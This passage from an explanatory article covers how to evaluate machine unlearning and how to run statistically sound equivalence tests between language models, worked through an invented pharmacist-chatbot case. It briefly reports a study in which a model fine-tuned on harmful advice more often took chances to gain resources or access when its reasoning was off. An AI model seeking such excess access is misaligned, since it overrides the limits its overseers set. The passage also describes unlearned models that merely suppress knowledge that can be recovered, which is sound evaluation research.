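Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, though someone could reasonably want a stricter definition. By their measure, the models held on average 40% more knowledge internally than their output probabilities showed, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. None of these models had been through unlearning, so the study shows that such a gap can exist but doesn't show that unlearning creates one.

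### Prompts that nobody tested

Both kinds of bound assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the claim covers. If they aren't, adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix the problem.

Suppose a tester sends 10,000 English prompts and never gets an answer the model was trained to forget, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of such answers. Suppose also that 1% of the model's users write in another language, and the model gives them the forgotten answer half the time. The rate over all users is then about 0.5%, roughly 17 times the bound. The calculation is correct, but the bound applies only to English prompts.

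Jones and colleagues partly solve the problem of scale by estimating how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and extrapolating from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But they assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution.

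*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts are too low if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. A kind that makes up one in 100 million prompts would probably be missing from a test of a million, but would appear about 100 times in ten billion.

### Looking inside the model

Even a test that covered every possible prompt wouldn't show what the model contains. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that two classifiers can give identical outputs while having different internal representations of the data.

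In an image classifier, for example, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer uses them to choose a label. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that unlearning methods could make a model stop naming a class by changing only the last layer. These models scored about as well on the usual accuracy measures as ones in which the methods could change every layer, even though the features from their earlier layers were intact.

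They also trained a linear probe on the features of models that had unlearned one class. The unlearned models in the table named the class correctly at most 0.2% of the time, but the probe often recognised it:

| Model | Probe accuracy on forgotten class, CIFAR-10 | Probe accuracy on forgotten class, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
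| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% |

The retrained models in the second row never saw the class, yet the probe recognised it 77% and 85% of the time. Features learned from dogs and horses also help the probe recognise cats, and the probe itself trains on labelled examples. A high probe score therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the class.

The relevant figure is the difference from the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's score is 15 points higher than the retrained model's. This agrees with the equivalence study described earlier, in which Habbati and colleagues' recovery measure was 93% for SalUn and 42% for a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, SalUn scores 7 points lower than the retrained model, so this probe gives no sign of leftover information there.

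*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for images by intervening in the models' intermediate layers. It concludes that most of the methods suppress information at the output rather than deleting it.

#### RULER

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) looked for internal differences in models that had passed the usual output checks. They trained small neural networks on ten tables of records, including medical and banking data, and used four methods to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. On average, all four methods preserved accuracy on the other records, and an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data was right about half the time.

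For each forgotten record, Cosma and Finke measured how similar its internal representation was in the unlearned and retrained models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They averaged these similarities and subtracted the median similarity for the retained records. A negative difference means that the two models agree less, on average, on forgotten records than on a typical retained record. The difference was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10.

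This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gaps were only 0.0008 to 0.0047, and Cosma and Finke didn't specify how large a gap would matter. They also compared an average with a median. A few poor matches pulled the retained records' average below their median, and the forgotten records could show a negative gap for the same reason, even if they matched just as well.

With the median, all 12 gaps were significant. When the researchers used averages for both groups instead, only 3 were significant on the same test, and 5 changed sign. To defend their measure, they report that pairs of independently retrained models gave gaps centred near zero. But when they trained the networks in small batches, as most developers do, the gap became positive for three of the four methods.

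#### A range of retrained models

Yong and colleagues set a stronger standard by retraining ten image classifiers without one class and measuring how much their representations varied by chance. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between two retrained models' representations of the missing class was typically between 0.78 and 0.84. Another retrained model fell within that range, but all seven unlearning methods produced models that fell below it. The SCRUB model scored 0.52, although it never predicted the forgotten class and was 99% accurate on the others.

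A difference from the retrained models doesn't prove that the information remains. The original model scored 0.58 before unlearning, so SCRUB moved it further from the retrained models. SCRUB may have scrambled the model's representation of the class without making it match what retraining would have produced.

A score inside the range wouldn't prove forgetting either. Yong and colleagues, who are more careful than most researchers about a failure to find a difference, label that result "no signature" and say it doesn't certify complete forgetting.

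### When the test supplies the answer

Some testers look for hidden knowledge by training an unlearned model a little more, or by searching for unusual prompts that bring the answers back. If the answers return, they usually conclude that the knowledge was there all along. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that the test may have taught the model the answers.

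Researchers trained a small language model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it couldn't have known any of these authors. Its accuracy on the other authors still rose significantly, probably because the right answers share patterns that a model can learn. If the model had been an unlearned one, a tester would have mistaken the same improvement for recovered knowledge.

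Prompts can also add information. Feng and colleagues developed a prompt using a model that had memorised the answers to WMDP's biology questions. The prompt raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% in a model that had not memorised the answers. It may have carried some of the answers, but it may also have helped the model use what it already knew.

The objection doesn't explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on the biology questions. After very brief training on other material, it scored 62.4%, almost as high as its 64.4% before unlearning. Such brief training could hardly have taught the model that many facts, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

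Tests can also miss knowledge that remains. Feng and colleagues used an adversarial prompt to ask an unlearned model the biology questions. The model got 53.9% right when they took the letter with the highest probability as its answer, but only 26.3% when they graded its written answers. A tester who used only the second method might conclude that the knowledge was gone. The choice of task can even reverse a comparison. One unlearning method reduced the rate at which the researchers could extract answers as letters, but tended to increase it for written answers.

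For these reasons, Feng and colleagues recommend that a test add as little information as possible and cover the different ways people will use the model. They also recommend testing whether a model has memorised particular texts. If it has, unlearning has failed, but they say a negative result "remains inconclusive".

Comparison with a retrained model can help to separate knowledge a model kept from knowledge it relearned. Yong and colleagues showed their classifiers a few images of the forgotten class and counted how many passes through those images each one needed to recognise it. Seven of the ten retrained models succeeded, after 44 to 48 passes, so relearning alone doesn't prove that a model kept any knowledge of the class. Models unlearned with SSD succeeded after only 25 to 35 passes, which suggests that they had kept something useful, although there were only three runs. Models unlearned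 with SCRUB needed only four or five, but their accuracy on all the other classes fell to zero, so they may have started to give every image the forgotten label.

### When outputs are all that matters

Some developers don't need to show that knowledge is gone. A company running a chatbot may only want to stop customers from seeing a private address or instructions for a weapon. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, calls suppressing outputs a more pragmatic option because complete removal is hard to guarantee. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding answers is often enough if the goal is only to control what a model writes.

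Removal might not even achieve that goal. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still draw something resembling him, because models generalise beyond their training data. An output filter might block more of these pictures, although filters are imperfect too.

This argument is convincing for claims about ordinary users of a model that stays on a company's servers. To support such a claim, the company needs a random sample of realistic requests, a stated limit on how often the model may reveal the information, and a confidence interval below that limit. Small internal differences matter little here. Cosma and Finke found no exploitable risk from the differences in their main experiment when an attacker could see only the classifier's outputs.

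The argument is weaker when other people can change the model. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can train the model further or run it without the filter. The company might also bring the information back by accident. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that harmless further training and compression can both restore it.

Output tests are also not enough when the claim is about the influence of training data. Bogen and colleagues note that someone who asks a company to delete their data under European privacy law may not be asking it to suppress any outputs, though how the law applies to trained models is still debated. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes the term "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a behaviour. Yoon and colleagues would keep "unlearning" for removing the influence of examples,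 so developers who use the word should say which meaning they intend.

Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, which makes the model better at mathematics in general. The model could later refuse to answer every problem in that collection and still keep the skill it gained from them. To find out whether the solutions' influence is gone, a tester would have to give new problems to both the unlearned model and one trained without the solutions.

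## Designing a comparison that could support the claim

Suppose a company runs a language model that answers pharmacists' questions. It has used unlearning to remove information about making nerve agents from the model, and it wants to tell customers that answers on other topics are unchanged. The company and its figures are invented. It would need to take the same steps to support this claim after a safety fine-tune.

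### Stating the claim

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything. "Answers on other topics are unchanged" leaves most of that open, so the company makes four decisions:

- The reference model is the original model. A retrained model would be the standard for whether the new one has forgotten nerve agents, but customers want to know how the service compares with the one they had.
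- The prompts are a random sample of questions from the past three months, with at most one per pharmacist. The company writes down in advance which questions count as being about nerve agents, so that it can't later exclude ones the new model got wrong.
- The score is accuracy, the share of answers that an automatic grader marks correct by comparing them with a pharmacist's reference answer.
- Both models run with the settings that customers use, including step-by-step reasoning before each answer.

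The last decision can matter a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. One test measured how often the model declined chances to gain more resources or access than it needed. The result was within 3 points of that for a model trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but 30 points lower when reasoning was off. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have no evidence about how the model behaves for customers who turn it off.

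The company also has to decide whether its claim covers only the sampled questions or all questions of this kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval, because another sample of questions might have given a different result. The company needs generalized accuracy because its customers will ask new questions.

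### Setting the margin

Pharmacists check the model's answers, but they miss about one wrong answer in 30. If accuracy fell by 3 points, they would act on roughly one more wrong answer per 1,000 questions. The company would withdraw the new model over a drop that large, so it sets the equivalence margin at 3 points.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gaps between its better and worse groups of models are 30 to 48 points. This shows that a 5-point difference is comparatively small, but not that it is harmless. The paper also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, which helps readers who would have chosen a different margin.

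Next, the company runs the unlearning method five times with different random seeds to check its margin against seed noise. Accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, well below the margin. If the standard deviation had been 3 points, the company could still have tested the one model it plans to release, but the result would have been weak evidence about the next model it made the same way. The company uses a separate set of questions to choose which of the five models to release, so that luck on the test questions can't affect the choice.

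Servers can add noise too. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the company's margin, so the company runs both models on the same server.

### What repeated answers are worth

The company first plans to use 200 prompts and collect five answers to each from both models. That makes 1,000 answers per model, but they aren't 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the new model does worse than the original on a question once, it will probably do worse on that question again. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. The usual correction is:

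equivalent number of independent answers = total answers / (1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if another answer to the same prompt is as informative as an answer to a new prompt, and 1 if it adds no information. In a small pilot, the company finds a correlation of 0.5, so its 1,000 answers carry as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 333, independent answers.

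When the company paired each answer from one model with an answer from the other in the pilot, exactly one was right in 12% of pairs. The table shows how precisely different plans would measure the change in accuracy.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt, each model | Equivalent independent answers | 90% interval extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 points either way |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 2.2 points |
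| 200 | 5 | 333 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 4.2 points |

With the original plan, even an observed change of zero would fail the equivalence test, because the confidence interval would extend past the 3-point margin. Collecting more answers to the same 200 prompts wouldn't help much, because no number of them could give more precision than 400 independent answers.

An analyst who ignored the clustering would calculate an interval of only 1.8 points either way. A model whose true accuracy had fallen by 3 points would then pass about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

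Errors of this size occur in real evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors calculated with and without clustering on three benchmarks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct, clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

Prompts can also be related to one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a collection that contains many variants of each template. When all 100 came from different templates, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much smaller for software tasks, where the typical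 correlation between tasks from the same code repository was about 0.03, so a tester needs to measure the correlation for the prompts being used.

The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole clusters, but this works poorly when there are few clusters. With ten templates, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu estimated the correlation from other problems beforehand and widened the intervals to match, which raised coverage to at least 93% for average accuracy. This correction didn't work well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

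### Choosing the number of prompts

New prompts are more informative than repeated answers, but they also cost more. The company pays a pharmacist $9 to write each reference answer, and spends $1 to generate and grade one answer from each model. The cheapest number of answers per prompt is then:

√(cost per prompt / cost per pair of answers × (1 − correlation) / correlation) = √(9 × 1) = 3

With a correlation of 0.5, three answers to one prompt are worth 1.5 independent ones.

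The sample-size formula for TOST given earlier assumes that the true difference is zero. The company thinks unlearning may have cost up to 1 point of accuracy, and it wants an 80% chance of passing if so. The test then has to distinguish a 1-point fall from a 3-point fall:

independent pairs = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.12 / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,850

That comes to about 1,233 prompts, which the company rounds up to 1,250. The expected standard error is 0.8 points, so the 90% interval will extend 1.3 points on either side of the estimate. The new model has a 96% chance of passing if its accuracy hasn't changed, an 80% chance if it has fallen by 1 point, and a 5% chance if it has fallen by 3 points.

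The comparison costs $15,000. Halving both the margin and the expected fall would raise that to $60,000. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, similarly lists how many prompts are needed to judge quality on a seven-point scale at different levels of precision. A 95% interval of ±0.2 points takes about 70 prompts, ±0.11 takes 220, and ±0.05 takes 1,100.

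A developer using a public benchmark may be able to look up the required number of questions. Singh calculated it from how often compressed models' answers flip between right and wrong. For a margin of 2 points, MMLU needs about 2,164 questions, while GPQA, a harder science exam, needs 749 because fewer answers flip. Unlearning may cause more or fewer flips than compression, so a pilot is still worthwhile.

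### A control that the test has to detect

A large sample can't make up for a grader that misses the errors that matter. If the grader catches only half of the new model's additional mistakes, a true fall of 3 points would look like a fall of 1.5, and the model would pass about 59% of the time. The confidence interval would still be narrow, because it doesn't account for grading errors.

Drug researchers face the same difficulty. If a new antidepressant and an old one have equal effects in a trial, both may have worked, or neither may have worked in these patients. In its notice of a draft of ICH E10, an international guidance on choosing control groups, the US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to reveal a real difference between two treatments, and says it is particularly important in equivalence trials. Researchers can check for it by adding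 a placebo group. If the old drug doesn't beat the placebo, its similarity to the new drug is no evidence that the new one works.

Giving patients a placebo can be unethical when an effective treatment exists, but a developer can make a model worse on purpose. Pharmacists found that the company's smaller model was right on 60% of such questions, compared with 90% for the original. The company builds a control by sending a random tenth of the prompts to the smaller model and the rest to the original, which lowers the true accuracy by 3 points. The grader doesn't know which answers come from the control. If the test works, it should show a significant fall of about 3 points.

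The control's effect should be about as large as the margin. In Kaplan's study of output quality, the margin was 0.3 points and the two controls lost 1.07 and 1.67 points. The judge clearly detected both losses, but that doesn't show directly that it would have detected a loss of 0.3. Earlier measurements had led Kaplan to expect the controls to lose only about half as much. The company avoids this uncertainty by basing the size of its control on pharmacists' judgements.

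A weakness of the company's control is that a small model may make obvious mistakes, while unlearning may cause subtle ones, such as a wrong dose for a child. The company could build a second control by continuing the unlearning until the error rate pharmacists find rises by about 3 points.

The analysis also needs a control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes simulating each main test before running any model, once with no effect and once with an effect of known size. The company simulates data in which accuracy falls by exactly 3 points and checks that its analysis finds equivalence about 5% of the time. If the analysis treated all 3,750 pairs of answers as independent, it would find equivalence about 12% of the time.

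### Running the comparison

The company fixes its grading rules and analysis before it collects any answers. Singh found that one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57% when only the rule for extracting its final answer changed. If the company chose the rule afterwards, it might pick one that happens to make the two models look alike.

The comparison also keeps the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, at the level customers use. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question.

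For each of the 1,250 prompts, the company subtracts the original model's average score from the new model's. The differences have a standard deviation of 28 points, and dividing this by the square root of 1,250 gives the standard error of 0.8 points. This calculation follows both of Miller's main recommendations for comparing two models, because it compares them on the same questions and accounts for the repeated answers.

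The company also collects a second set of answers from the original model and compares it with the first. The true difference is zero, so a large observed difference would point to a mistake in the set-up. In the study of output quality, Kaplan ran a control that should have matched the original model apart from rounding errors. On one of two models, the control scored 0.14 points lower, a difference that was statistically significant but within the margin of 0.3. Kaplan couldn't find the cause. Without that control, a reader might have blamed a similar loss on the technique being tested.

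These extra checks need no new reference answers. At 50 cents per answer, the second set and the 3-point control together add $3,750, a quarter of the cost of the main comparison.

Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty automatic graders add. In Kaplan's study of drift, the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. But Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Kaplan measured how often one grader scored the same answer differently, whereas Messing also counted the effects of changing the grader or the wording of its instructions. Some of these effects cancel when the same grader scores both models, but a grader's leniency toward a kind of error that only the new model makes does not. The company should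 therefore repeat part of the comparison with another grader and have pharmacists check a sample.

### Three results and what the company can write

The control works as intended. Its accuracy is 3.2 points below the original's, with a 90% interval from 2.2 to 4.2. The original model's two sets of answers differ by only 0.2 points. What the company can say about the new model depends on the main result:

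| Result | Change in accuracy | 90% interval (points) | What the company can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | −0.5 points | −1.8 to +0.8 | "Accuracy on other questions changed by less than 3 points." |
| Different | −4.8 points | −6.1 to −3.5 | "Accuracy on other questions fell by more than 3 points." |
| Undecided | −2.1 points | −3.4 to −0.8 | "Accuracy on other questions fell by about 2 points, and we can't rule out a fall of more than 3." |

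Each sentence should include the estimate, the interval, the number of prompts and the settings. The first, in full, might read: "On 1,250 questions that pharmacists asked between March and May, excluding questions about nerve agents, the new model's accuracy was 0.5 points lower than the original's (90% interval: 1.8 lower to 0.8 higher). We decided in advance that a change of less than 3 points would be acceptable."

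Even with the best result, the company can't write that "answers are unchanged", because one model was right and the other wrong in 12% of pairs, compared with 6% when the original model answered twice. The company should report both figures alongside the change in accuracy.

With a standard error of 0.8 points, a change has to be larger than about 1.6 points to be significant, and any change smaller than about 1.7 points passes the equivalence test, so every non-significant result would also show equivalence. In the original plan with 200 prompts, a change of up to 3.7 points would have been non-significant, and no result could have shown equivalence.

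If the result is inconclusive, the company shouldn't keep adding prompts until the model passes, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false pass more likely. It could plan several checks in advance with stricter thresholds, or run a new test on fresh prompts. But if accuracy really fell by 2.1 points, a new test with an 80% chance of passing would need about 6,100 prompts and cost about $73,000, so repairing the model might be cheaper.

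### Claims about several subjects or benchmarks

An overall average can hide serious damage to a subject with few questions. Toxicology, which is closely related to nerve agents, makes up only 4% of the pharmacists' questions. If accuracy on toxicology fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by 0.8 points, and the model would still pass about 86% of the time.

Kaplan's work on drift began with a similar result from a preliminary run, in which the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them clearly shifted.

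The company should therefore test toxicology separately. With a margin of 5 points and the same variability, it would need about 275 toxicology prompts, rather than the roughly 50 in the main sample, to have an 80% chance of passing if nothing has changed.

To claim that accuracy is unchanged both on toxicology and on pharmacists' questions overall, the company has to pass both tests. Likewise, a developer who claims that a model is unchanged on ten benchmarks has to pass all ten tests, each with its own margin.

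A joint claim of equivalence across all ten benchmarks doesn't need a correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, the model is outside the margin on at least one benchmark. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that benchmark, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten. Researchers who run many difference tests usually do correct for the extra false alarms, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models' scores, can do this automatically.

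As with the two tests inside TOST, the largest p-value decides the result, so the developer would report the largest of the ten.

A joint claim has lower power than a claim about a single benchmark. If a model is unchanged and each of ten independent tests has 80% power, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 98% power per test, and therefore roughly 1.8 times as many questions per benchmark.

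If a developer reports only the benchmarks that passed, the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons, because a model exactly at the margin on all ten benchmarks would pass at least one about 40% of the time.

Pooling the results requires less data, but it supports only a claim about the average. In Kaplan's study of output quality, a model that stored its parameters in 4 bits passed the equivalence test when all 220 prompts were pooled. The paper concludes that the model was indistinguishable from the original to within 0.3 points in every subject tested. However, the published intervals for Chinese prose and difficult problems extend beyond 0.3, so those two results are inconclusive by the paper's own rule. The evidence supports equivalence on average and in the other three subjects.

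### When the sample is fixed and too small

Sometimes a developer can't get more questions. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions, has only 198. At the flip rate Singh found for GPQA, a test of that size could meet a margin of about 4.6 points with 80% power, but no smaller. Asking each question several times can help. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

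The developer can still report the interval and the smallest margin it would support. Suppose the pharmacists' company could test only its original 200 prompts and found that accuracy fell by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from a 3.5-point fall to a 2.7-point gain. The company could write: "We did not show that accuracy stayed within 3 points. The data are inconsistent with a change of more than about 3.5 points."

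*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds". It doesn't treat them as proof of equivalence, because they come from the data and not from a decision about how much change would matter. One bound is so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive. Kaplan reports the same kind of figure for drift and, where the data can't rule out a 5-point change, says only that nothing was detected.

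Singh allows a developer who knows beforehand that the sample will be too small to choose a wider margin, as long as the report states the margin and the developer can defend it. Singh does not allow the developer to call a non-significant difference equivalence. Singh also recommends publishing the result for every question. Other testers could then add their own questions and combine the results, so a comparison that was too small to settle the matter could become part of one that is large enough.
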